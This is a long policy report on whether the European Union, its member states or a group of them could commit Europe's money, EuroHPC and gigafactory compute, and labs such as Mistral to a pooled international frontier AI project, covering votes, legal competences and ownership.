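# Who would represent Europe in pooling frontier AI: the European Union or its member states

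## What would pooling frontier AI ask of Europe, and who could answer?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build most of them, largely in the United States and China, each with its own chips and staff. In a pooled project, several states would instead develop frontier AI together and contribute the money, computing power, laboratories and staff.

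If someone offered Japan or Canada a place in such a project, the national government would answer. It is less obvious who would answer for Europe. The European Union is a legal person and can sign treaties in its own name, but its 27 member states can sign them too, and they control far larger budgets. Some of Europe's public supercomputers have several owners, and the leading European models belong to companies such as the French developer Mistral.

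### What a pooled project would look like

Nobody has built a pooled frontier AI project, so the details have to come from proposals. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes pooling the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian AI project, possibly spread over several sites. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for one, according to CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, a think-tank blueprint.

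Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal borrows from Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and would have the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands as its nine founders. They would buy shares in the project, spread its data centres over their territories, hire one or more companies to do the development, and stop frontier training anywhere else. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, but the note is still useful because it gives figures for what members would owe.

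That founders' list includes two EU countries but not the Union, which the draft invites later, in the same sentence as China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes an American-led partnership with allied states, likewise suggests "some EU/NATO allies like the Netherlands or France" as investors. None of this settles who is legally able to join. Forethought picks Germany and the Netherlands for their leverage, because the chip industry depends on them. But the proposals do suggest that an invitation might go to a few member states and not to the Union.

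As of early December 2026, no government has announced a pooled project that Europe could join. There was much AI diplomacy in the autumn, but most of it was about rules. In September, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also raised the possibility of a new international supervisory body. The same month, Washington and Beijing agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories agreed on predictable regulation, quick results in transparency and verification, and rigorous evaluation.

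A few initiatives involve some sharing. The United States and 16 other countries endorsed a plan in October to widen researchers' access to advanced computing and try new ways of funding science, as IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported. Canada is joining the supercomputer network of EuroHPC, a joint body of the Union, participating states and private members, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). Neither initiative is a joint effort to build a frontier model.

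The closest thing to a pooled project is the non-profit AI research lab that seven EU member states and the Commission launched on 2 December. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) puts its starting resources at more than €1 billion, and it is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab lets Europeans pool resources among themselves, but it doesn't settle who would speak for them in a project with Americans, Canadians or Japanese.

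### Five contributions

Committing something means promising it with the legal power and practical means to deliver it. A pooled project would need five things from Europe, and they differ enough that one European body might be able to commit some but not the rest.

Signing the agreement is the least demanding requirement. It makes the signatory a party, meaning a state or organisation bound by the agreement. Other members will hold that party responsible if a payment is late or a data centre never opens, even if someone else was supposed to provide it.

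Pooling would also require money, possibly far more than Europe has ever budgeted for research. Forethought projects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and it wants the project to fund runs several times larger than would otherwise happen. Under its plan, the eight founders other than the United States would together hold 15% of the shares and pay in proportion. If the project raised $1 trillion, they would owe $150 billion, or just under $19 billion each on average. The Union's annual budget is a little under €200 billion, and governments have already promised most of it to farmers, poorer regions and existing programmes.

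Compute means the AI chips and data centres that train and run models. A member could host a new site or offer time on existing machines. Hosting also requires land, permits and a great deal of electricity. Forethought proposes placing half of the project's compute in the United States and half with other founders, and fitting the data centres with kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could use. A European host would therefore have to accept that foreign governments could turn off a facility on its soil.

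Pooling laboratories mainly means pooling their weights and staff. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. They are awkward to contribute because a partner who has copied them cannot convincingly give them back. Forethought proposes encrypting the project's weights and giving each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders. This protects models the project trains itself, but does little for a company deciding whether to contribute models it already has. Chatham House, writing about a public body for AI safety research, expects commercial labs to keep their data, model designs and engineering know-how to themselves unless the law obliges them to share. Staff are even harder to promise because engineers can resign.

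The last contribution is accepting inspection and rules, which would also bind people who never signed the agreement. Under Forethought's proposal, members could allow a training run above 10^27 arithmetic operations only with the project's approval and with oversight to check that the resulting model could not meaningfully automate AI research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require reports at regular intervals, whenever training passes set levels of compute, and whenever staff detect a worrying capability. It also proposes risk thresholds beyond which work must stop. To honour such terms, a European party would need the power to send inspectors into a private company in Paris or Munich and halt work that broke the rules. If Europe refused, it might be barred from accumulating large amounts of compute. The Future of Life Institute (2024) describes a scheme that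 pairs a single facility for frontier training with a verification body and allows such accumulation only by countries that sign up to verifiable safe practices.

### Three candidates

Europe could join a pooling agreement in three ways. The Union could sign once in its own name. Member states could act separately, with Germany, France or Poland each deciding whether to join and on what terms. Or a group of member states could agree on a common position and contribution, then deal with outsiders together, perhaps through a legal body they own jointly. These options can be combined, since the Union and its members often sign the same treaty.

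Bargaining power is one argument for the group. Forethought recommends that a few democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, because together they would get better terms and could check American power more effectively afterwards. The coalition would not have to be European, and a Dutch government concerned about the chip trade might see Japan and South Korea as more natural partners.

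National governments would still have a say if the Union represented Europe. Three institutions share the work of representing it. The Commission, which has one member from each country and a large civil service, proposes EU laws, manages the budget and usually conducts negotiations with other countries, but it cannot bind the Union to a treaty alone. The Council, where ministers of the 27 governments sit, authorises the talks, approves the signature and concludes the agreement. (The European Council is a separate institution, in which presidents and prime ministers set the Union's general direction.) The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, passes most laws and the yearly budget together with the Council. Many international agreements also need its consent, including any with important consequences for the budget, which a pooled project would surely have.

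What these institutions may do depends on competence, which is the power to act in a field. The EU treaties either give this power to the Union or leave it to its member states.

Exclusive competence means that only the Union may make binding law in the field. Member states may act there only when the Union empowers them to or when they are carrying out its rules. In trade policy, the standard example, France cannot negotiate its own tariffs with Japan.

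Under shared competence, both the Union and its member states may make law, but member states may do so only where the Union has not already acted. Their power to legislate therefore shrinks as EU legislation grows. Energy, transport and the single market are shared competences. Research is a parallel competence, so Union action does not stop member states from acting too.

### Why the number of seats matters

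Chatham House explains that each CERN member state has one vote and the council decides by simple majority. Suppose a pooled AI project copied these rules, cost €100 billion and had ten non-European members, which together had four times the EU's economic output. Europe might hold one seat through the Union, three seats through three large member states that produce half of the EU's output, or 27 seats if every member state joined separately. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be similar in any real case.

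| European seats | European votes | Europe's bill if every seat pays the same | Europe's bill if members pay by economic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 11 (9%) | €9 billion | €20 billion |
| 3 | 3 of 13 (23%) | €23 billion | €11 billion |
| 27 | 27 of 37 (73%) | €73 billion | €20 billion |

With 27 seats, the Europeans could win every vote whenever they agreed, and the other ten members would have little reason to accept that. With one seat and payment by economic size, Europe would pay €20 billion for its vote, while the others would pay an average of €8 billion each. The three large states do best on these numbers, with 23% of the votes for 11% of the cost, but the remaining 24 EU countries would have no vote and no claim on the results. Non-EU members, large EU states and small EU states thus have reasons to want different arrangements, even before legal questions are considered.

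The calculation changes if votes depend on financial contributions. In Forethought's design, the United States holds 52% of the votes and can pass any ordinary decision alone, however many Europeans take part. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, four can block, so Germany and the Netherlands would need two allies. If the Union took a single founding seat in place of both, there would be eight founders and three could block. The Union would also need two allies, so merging the seats would not make it harder for Europe to block a major decision under the founders' rule.

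Splitting Europe's stake among the member states could leave Europe without a place on the governing board. Forethought's plan gives places only to countries with more than 1% of the investment. A single 5% European stake would exceed that threshold, but split into 27 equal parts it would come to less than 0.2% each. However, the plan reserves votes for countries while letting any "economic area" buy shares, and it doesn't specify which the Union would be. European negotiators would want that provision rewritten before they paid.

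### Signing and owning

The parties would bargain over seats. A harder problem is that Europe may have no single body that both owns what it promises and is able to sign the agreement.

If the Union signed a pooling agreement, it might promise a model's weights, a thousand engineers and half the running time of a large supercomputer. But a company owns the weights and employs the engineers, and part of the running time may belong to the country that helped pay for the machine. The Union would have to buy these resources, persuade the company and the country to provide them, or pass a law before it could deliver most of what it had promised. If France signed alone, it could promise French money and French public machines, but not another country's share of a jointly owned computer, and it could not accept project rules that contradict EU law.

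Companies, by contrast, own much of what a project would want, but only states and international organisations can make treaties. Under Forethought's plan, a company could buy shares and collect profits without voting. Companies can still make their own promises, and in Europe they have begun to. On 3 December, French President Emmanuel Macron and Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that eight large European groups would work together on AI projects, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported.

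The new seven-country lab shows the same split on a small scale. According to the Élysée, the founding private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to provide time on public computers, and the Commission offers strong support and faster approvals. Bringing the lab into a wider project would require agreement from the private partners, the countries and the Commission.

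## Who owns and controls Europe's public AI compute?

Compute is the contribution that Europe's public bodies come closest to owning outright. They buy many of their largest machines through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which owns the biggest supercomputers it helps to buy. Since January 2026, EuroHPC JU can also support AI gigafactories, very large computing sites that private companies will mostly pay for. Under the current gigafactory tender, it will be a customer of these sites and own no part of them.

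### How EuroHPC shares a supercomputer

Under Regulation 2021/1173, which governs it, EuroHPC has three kinds of member: the Union, represented by the Commission; participating states, which include EU countries and others such as Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom; and private members, which are industry associations. A non-EU country can apply to join once it is associated with Horizon Europe, the Union's main research programme, or the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital infrastructure. An associated country usually pays into the programme so that its organisations can take part.

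JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, shows how the members divide the funding and control of a machine. It ranks among the ten most powerful systems in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Buying it and running it for several years costs about €500 million. EuroHPC pays half with Union money, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine. The Jülich centre, as the hosting entity, provides the building, power and staff and operates the computer under an agreement with EuroHPC. After at least five years, EuroHPC can transfer ownership to the centre.

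The Union gets access time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, up to 50%. EuroHPC awards the Union's half of the time on JUPITER to users from across Europe, while German institutions award the other half. The Union pays a smaller share of the cost, up to 35%, for mid-range machines such as Vega in Slovenia, and EuroHPC owns those jointly with the host country.

The Union holds half the votes on EuroHPC's governing board as a single block. When the board decides about a particular supercomputer, the participating states divide the other half in proportion to what each has paid towards that machine. Such a decision needs 75% of all votes. Germany is the only state that paid for JUPITER, so the Commission and the German government have to agree on decisions about it.

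Even with that agreement, JUPITER would be small for a frontier project. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rulebook for the gigafactory tender, puts JUPITER's capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents, measured against an Nvidia chip from 2022. If each H100-equivalent sustained 400 trillion useful operations per second, a reasonable rate for an H100 in training, the whole machine would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, the level above which Forethought's draft treaty would require a pooled project's approval.

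### AI factories

In 2024 the Council amended EuroHPC's rules to create AI factories. Each combines a supercomputer suited to AI with data and support staff, and is intended mainly for start-ups and other small companies. There are now 19, along with 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The same release lists 12 supercomputers, including Alice Recoque in France, which will not arrive until 2027.

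The exact amount of money available to the AI factories is hard to establish. Warso and Keseru (2026) report in *From Frameworks to Factories* that the Commission aimed for total investment of up to €10 billion in supercomputers and AI factories between 2021 and 2027, including contributions from the Union, member states and private partners. They warn that headline figures for European AI often mix actual spending with future commitments and political pledges. By law, the Union may contribute up to €4.12 billion to all of EuroHPC's work, including quantum computing, and the participating states must at least match its contribution.

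The Union paid half the cost of JUPITER, but its ceiling for EuroHPC is too low to do the same for gigafactories, which are much larger. Each will cost at least €4–5 billion by the tender's estimate, and EuroHPC wants up to seven. Half the cost of seven would be at least €14 billion, over three times the ceiling.

### The rules for gigafactories

The Council of the European Union therefore wrote a different formula for gigafactories in Article 12b, which *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added to EuroHPC's rules. According to the regulation, the existing AI factories can develop mainly "middle-range" models, and the next generation of frontier models is expected to need sites with at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

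A gigafactory must be in an EU member state, and a consortium of companies or other organisations builds and runs it. The Union can pay up to 17% of the investment in computing infrastructure, which covers chips, storage, networks and similar equipment. One or more participating states must at least match that amount. The consortium pays for the rest of the equipment, as well as the building and the running costs.

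The Union can contribute in two ways. It can pay towards the equipment, in which case EuroHPC owns the corresponding part for at least five years. If the consortium later takes over that part, the Union receives access time worth its remaining value. Or the Union can promise in advance to buy access time worth up to the same 17%, in which case EuroHPC owns no equipment but has a contract for at least five years. In both cases, the Union and the states receive access time in proportion to what they pay.

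The regulation gives the public side some control over the whole site, including the parts it doesn't pay for. The consortium's coordinator, which represents it legally, must have its headquarters in the Union and be under the control of people or organisations established there. Each gigafactory will also have a public governance body, where the Commission sits with the states that fund that site. The consortium runs daily operations, but it needs this body's prior approval for three things:

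- access agreements with third-country entities, if they might raise concerns about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
- major changes in ownership, control or financing, or moving critical assets out of the Union;
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

The regulation also provides for an "AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement" between EuroHPC and a third country. This would specify when entities controlled by that country could join a consortium or use a gigafactory, and the usual restrictions on foreign members would in principle no longer apply to them. EuroHPC, a computing agency, would sign the agreement itself, though it is not one of the three candidates for representing Europe. But the agreement would only settle who is eligible, so EuroHPC couldn't use it to promise another country a member state's access time, let alone a company's.

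### A €4 billion example

Suppose the computing equipment for a gigafactory with 100,000 chips costs €4 billion. The Union could contribute at most 17%, or €680 million. If the participating states only matched this, the consortium would have to cover the remaining €2.64 billion, plus the cost of the building and operations. The Union would get computing time equivalent to 17,000 chips, the states together would get the same amount, and the consortium would keep the equivalent of 66,000 chips, or about two thirds.

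These chip numbers work best for the capital option. If the Union buys time instead, it pays in instalments over about five years for a managed service with software and support, at a price the bidder proposes. According to a note from the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), negotiators deliberately defined the purchase by its value to account for the operating costs of access. So €680 million could well buy less than 17% of the running time.

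At the rate assumed for JUPITER, the Union's 17,000 chips would take about four years and eight months to perform 10^27 operations, nearly the full length of the contract. The full 100,000 chips would take between nine and ten months. A pooled project would therefore finish much sooner if it could use the Union's share of time in one block on all the chips. The tender covers such requests and mentions training large models, but it only requires consortia to make their best efforts to provide an undivided allocation, and both sides must agree on the timing.

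### Who could offer the time to a pooled project?

Each share in the example has a different owner, so each would need a different decision.

EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the Union's 17,000 chips. A decision needs the Union's vote and the votes of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of those states' combined population. If all 27 take part, at least 15 must vote in favour. Neither the Commission alone nor France and Germany together could therefore promise computing time on these chips.

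Even a unanimous board would have to follow the regulation, which reserves the Union's time for users in a member state or in a country associated to one of three EU programmes. The United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and New Zealand have associated to at least part of Horizon Europe. The United States has not, so an American laboratory could not use this time from California. A pooled project might qualify by setting up a legal entity in the Netherlands, for example, and applying as a user established there. The regulation doesn't address a project of that kind, and the public governance body could still object to its foreign members. The Council, which adopted the regulation under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, could amend it to remove the doubt.

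Two provisions would help a project that qualified. The board can make special rules for work it considers strategic for the Union, and EuroHPC can hold competitions for free access to develop open frontier models. The competitions are poorly suited to pooling, however, because the resulting models must be widely available to European public authorities, scientists and businesses, which would rule out the jointly locked weights that Forethought proposes.

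The states' 17,000 chips are easier to offer. In an FAQ published before the tender, EuroHPC JU tells member states that they decide how to manage, allocate and use their capacity. The rule about associated countries applies only to the Union's computing time. A German government could therefore offer its share of a German gigafactory to a project with American members without asking the other 26 countries.

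But the government would still need approval if the foreign users raised security concerns, because the tender applies user screening to the whole site. The hosting agreement for each gigafactory will set out how its public governance body works, but the governing board's voting formula gives some idea of who might be able to block an offer. On matters relating to the public governance body, the Union has half of the board's votes, the states divide the other half according to their contributions, and a decision needs 75%. In the tender's example, two states contribute €120 million and €80 million, which gives them 30% and 20% of the votes. The Union and the larger contributor could approve an offer together, but the Union and the smaller one would have only 70%. If one country paid the entire national share, it and the Commission would each have a veto.

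A state can't easily avoid these limits by paying more. It may buy time beyond the amount that matches the Union's contribution, but that spending must comply with EU state aid rules, which the Commission enforces. Donating the time to EuroHPC, which the regulation allows, wouldn't help either, because the donated hours become Union time, primarily for start-ups and other small companies.

The consortium can rent out its remaining 66,000 chips by contract, including to foreign customers that pass the screening. A pooled project could become one of those customers without any European government joining it, but Europe would then be selling compute rather than contributing it. To count this capacity as its contribution, a government would have to pay the consortium for it. Companies' own sites, such as Mistral's data centres, are outside this system unless their owners include them in a gigafactory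 bid.

Hosting part of the project would be harder still. The tender requires staff of the hosting entity or coordinator to run critical services from within the EU, and it calls for infrastructure that is immune from interference under foreign law. Operational data, including logs, must stay in the EU. It is difficult to see how a gigafactory could accept Forethought's kill switches or let foreign inspectors see the logs under these terms.

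### The call for seven sites

EuroHPC opened the gigafactory tender on 30 July 2026. The Commission had planned it for the first quarter, according to its *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026). The tender has two lots, one for four medium-sized sites and the other for three large sites.

| Per site | Lot 1: four medium sites | Lot 2: three large sites |
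|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Union money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further Union money in phase 2, if available | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

EuroHPC had told governments that bidders could choose between the capital and purchase options, but the tender offers only the purchase option. The consortia will therefore own the equipment at all seven sites, and payments will start only when a site is ready, which may be up to 18 months after signature. This protects public money if construction fails. But the Union will have no equipment of its own to bring into a pooled project, and it will have no remaining claim on a site once the contract ends.

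The Union's firm commitment is also much smaller than 17% of seven full-sized gigafactories. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), only about €1 billion of EU money is secure, against a headline investment of €30 billion. Another €4 billion depends on member states agreeing on the next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, and on the Union setting up a successor to EuroHPC. At the example's price of €40,000 per chip, €1 billion would pay for about 25,000 chips across the seven sites, roughly as many as JUPITER has, and the matching national money would pay for the same number again.

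Finding bidders and national money has been slow. In October the Commission moved the first deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that this was to let all member states finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments. At the end of November, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported a further extension to 30 December, presumably for the large sites, with award decisions still due in early 2027.

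These delays suggest that national governments might struggle to fund a pooled project quickly. The first phase of a medium-sized gigafactory requires €100 million from national budgets, less than 1% of what an average founder would owe under Forethought's plan.

National governments also have trouble agreeing on where to build. Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as taking part in the lot for large sites. Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for the first phase, but they still had no agreement on a gigafactory in late October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

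Companies have made more progress in the north. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton plan to bid for a single gigafactory with sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). In a cross-border project, each host state is responsible for funding only the site on its own territory. To get all of the gigafactory's public computing time, a pooled project might have to negotiate with four governments as well as EuroHPC.

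The call also admits companies from countries including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026). However, the coordinator must be under European control.

Foreign customers may matter more than foreign builders. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable will probably include the American cloud providers on which Europe wants to depend less. The tender allows these "hyperscalers" to become anchor customers, large, long-term buyers whose contracts help to finance construction. They may keep control over how they operate the capacity they rent, and the services they sell from it may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future also questions whether European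 companies, researchers and public bodies will need computing sites of this kind and size.

The tender documents partly address the first criticism. Bidders must explain how they will broaden their customer base over time, and user screening covers all of the hyperscalers' capacity. These rules are safeguards against a dangerous user, but they do much less to make the compute available for a European contribution. In the €4 billion example, one American cloud company could rent more chips than the Union and the participating states have between them. The public governance body could refuse that contract at the start on security grounds. After approval, however, European governments that wanted the chips for a pooled project would have to wait for the contract to end or pay the company to give them up.

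## Who could bring Mistral and other private labs into a project?

Mistral is the European company with the best chance of building leading general-purpose models. Several European governments invest in it, buy from it or regulate it. But a government that wanted to bring it into a pooled project would have to persuade it, pay it or find a law that compels it.

### Who owns Mistral

In September 2026, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Samsung Electronics led the round, with the American investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) lists industrial companies such as ASML and Nvidia among the investors, along with American venture funds such as Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed. It also lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the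 French public investment bank Bpifrance, and Belfius, a bank that Belgium nationalised in 2011.

If all €3 billion went into new shares, the round's investors together bought about 14% of the company, so Samsung bought less than that. Investors had put in about €2.8 billion over four earlier rounds, based on figures from Mistral's law firm, Orrick (2026).

Mistral's founders, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, probably still make most of the decisions. In September 2025 the company said they together kept majority control, according to AFP. The 2026 funding round may have changed that. If they held just over half the shares before it, selling another 14% of the company would have left them with about 43% of the votes, unless their shares carry extra votes. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) also names three early advisers as major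 shareholders, including Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, has the clearest position of any outside investor. In 2025 it paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral, counting all shares that employees and others might still receive, and a seat on the company's Strategic Committee, which ASML (2025) describes as an advisory role. Its stake would have fallen to a little over 9% if it had bought none of the new shares, but it took part in the round.

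The public stakes are harder to measure. Bpifrance has invested in Mistral since the first round but kept the size of its first two investments confidential, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*.

The Union's stake in Mistral is indirect and almost certainly tiny. The Commission has committed €1 billion to the Scaleup Europe Fund, which aims to reach €5 billion with money from pension funds, foundations, insurers and others. If the fund reached that target and put €500 million into Mistral, it would own about 2.4% of the company, and the Union's one-fifth share of the fund would give it about 0.5%. That share would be closer to 1% if the fund were still at €2.5 billion, the sum of the Commission's commitment and the private pledges that Science|Business reported for the end of 2025.

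The Commission cannot tell the Scaleup Europe Fund how to vote on a particular deal. The Swedish investment firm EQT manages the fund and makes all investment decisions on commercial grounds. According to the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund* page, the Commission takes part in the fund's governance on equal terms with other investors and does not direct individual investments.

The fund must ensure that the companies it supports keep most of their value creation, including intellectual property, in the Union or in countries associated with Horizon Europe. Science|Business adds that the fund's guidelines and the terms of each investment will contain economic security safeguards. The fund could therefore have grounds to object if Mistral moved its best models to a project in the United States, which is not associated with Horizon Europe, but it would have no comparable grounds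 for making Mistral join a project.

### Mistral's data centres and their customers

Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that Mistral often builds 40-megawatt clusters, has a 25-megawatt site in Sweden and plans an 80-megawatt site in France for 2027 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). At his rule of thumb of 2 kilowatts per chip, the French site would run about 40,000 chips. Mistral buys and connects the servers, while partners provide the buildings, transformers and cooling. A pooled project using these sites might therefore need those partners' agreement as well as Mistral's.

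Mistral wants a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2029. Mensch put the cost at $50 billion over five years, roughly 14 times what Mistral raised in September. To help pay for it, Mistral is selling computing time before it builds the machines. ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts have committed to buy capacity for around five years, with no early exit. Almost none of the planned capacity existed in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*).

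Caisse des Dépôts is a French public financial institution, so its purchase gives the French state a claim on some of Mistral's compute. It had already signed a framework agreement with Mistral in May, covering generative AI tools and chip capacity for 19 entities in its group, including Bpifrance, which is also a Mistral shareholder. Caisse des Dépôts (2026) expected to start with nearly 40,000 software licences and go up to 100,000 users.

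But buying computing time doesn't make the state a part-owner of the machines. Caisse des Dépôts could offer a pooled project only the hours it has bought, and only if its contract lets it pass them on. It also needs those hours for its own staff and services. Other customers have claims on the machines too. In July, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing infrastructure, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

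### Other European labs

Kyutai, also in Paris, is a non-profit laboratory that develops speech models. Its funders are telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel, CMA CGM head Rodolphe Saadé and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to NeuronFeed, it has no commercial plans and publishes models under a licence that allows reuse with attribution. A pooled project can already use these models, but it would need the agreement of the laboratory's management, and perhaps its donors, to change the researchers' programme.

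AMD, which is based in California, bought Helsinki's Silo AI in 2024 for about $665 million. The Finnish government could invite Silo's engineers into a project, but AMD would decide whether to release them from their current work. Google has owned DeepMind, a London lab, since 2014. DeepMind is far stronger than any lab in the EU, but because the United Kingdom has left the Union, neither the EU nor its member states have much influence over the lab.

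A lab's location is therefore a poor guide to who can commit it to a project. Mistral's founders can probably commit Mistral, but the decision for Silo would rest with its owner, AMD.

### Blocking a transfer and ordering a contribution

Governments have several ways to stop a company from giving technology to foreigners. In June, as Landauro and Howcroft note, the United States limited foreign access to two advanced models from Anthropic, a private company. Forcing a company to hand over its technology is much harder, and governments would have to do that to bring an unwilling company into a pooled project.

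| Lever | Who holds it | Can it block a transfer abroad? | Can it order a contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or subsidy | The Union, governments, public banks | If the company accepted such a term | Only what the company agreed to deliver |
| Shareholding | Founders and investors | With enough votes or a veto | Only with control, and within company law |
| Investment screening | The country where the company is | If a foreign investor buys control or a large stake | No |
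| Export licence | National authorities, under EU rules | If the technology is controlled and leaves the Union | No |
| AI Act | The Commission | No, but it can restrict a model on the EU market | No, but it can demand access for evaluation |
| Compulsory purchase | National parliaments and governments | Yes, as the new owner | Yes for assets, with compensation, but not for staff |

### Contracts, subsidies and shares

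A contract is the simplest way to get weights from a willing company. France could pay Mistral for a licence that lets a pooled project copy a model and train it further, while Mistral keeps the original. If Mistral later refused to hand over the weights, a French court could order it to do so, unless delivery had become impossible or would cost Mistral far more than it was worth to the project.

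The French state has some bargaining power as a customer. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's clients include France's digital administration, its employment service and its armed forces ministry. He also argued for concentrating public spending on European AI instead of spreading subsidies. Within the limits of procurement law, a government could make future contracts depend on cooperation with a project. But Mistral earns about 70% of its revenue outside France, so it could survive turning down a French contract.

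Subsidies work the same way, except that the state aid rules give the Union a say in what France or Germany can offer. The Union can attach conditions to its own research grants, including a right to object when a company wants to transfer the results to an owner in a country outside Horizon Europe. This right covers only research the Union has funded.

Shares give their owners more influence, but none of the public investors appears to own enough to control Mistral. Even a majority shareholder may not, under French company law, sacrifice the company's interests to benefit itself at the other shareholders' expense. Managers who give away valuable assets for such a purpose can face criminal charges. If France did gain control of Mistral, it would still have to arrange fair payment for the weights or buy out the other owners.

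### Investment screening

Investment screening lets a government examine a foreign purchase for risks to security or public order. In August 2025, after reports that Apple was considering a bid for Mistral, the French MP Sophia Chikirou asked the government in *Préserver Mistral AI* how it would stop a foreign takeover and whether it would make public investment conditional on keeping national control.

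The economy minister already has the main tool, the power to approve foreign investments. France requires prior approval when a foreign investor takes control of a company in a sensitive field or buys part of its business, and AI research is on the list of critical technologies. An investor from outside the European Economic Area also needs approval to cross 25% of the votes in an unlisted company. Samsung's purchase was well below that level if its votes were proportional to its investment.

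The minister can approve a deal, refuse it or attach conditions, such as keeping research in France. Such a condition could stop a foreign-run project that bought Mistral from moving the work abroad. It would not apply to an ordinary licence for a copy of the weights, because the project would not be buying the company or part of its business.

France would decide whether to allow an investment in Mistral, and the Commission could only advise. Under the EU's 2019 screening regulation, other member states can comment on an investment and the Commission can issue an opinion. France must consider that opinion. Where a programme of Union interest such as Horizon Europe is at stake, it must take the utmost account of the opinion and explain any decision not to follow it.

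The Council and the Parliament agreed on a revision of this regulation in December 2025. It requires every member state to screen foreign investments in a common set of sensitive areas, including AI, and also covers investments made by EU companies under foreign control. The host country still makes the final decision. The new duties start after a transition period, so the 2019 rules would still govern a deal in December 2026. The revision closes gaps in countries with weak screening, but it gives the Union no power to bring a lab into a project.

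### Export licences

Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Emails and downloads can count as exports, so the regulation covers sending controlled software or technical data from Paris to a server in Canada, but generally not to one in Munich. The Union adopts the common list of controlled items, and national authorities grant or refuse the licences.

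In an answer about Mistral's work for France's armed forces and allies, Mensch told the inquiry that export controls apply to the company's dual-use technology. That doesn't mean every transfer of weights needs a licence. The Union's 2025 update of the common list added quantum computers, advanced chips and chip-making equipment, but not the weights of general-purpose models. The rules also exempt most software already in the public domain, which makes openly released weights hard to control.

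National governments can go further. They may require a licence for an unlisted item for public security reasons. They must also be able to stop exports that would contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in some cases, to military use in a country under an arms embargo. So France could probably impose export controls on Mistral's unreleased weights if it wanted to stop a transfer.

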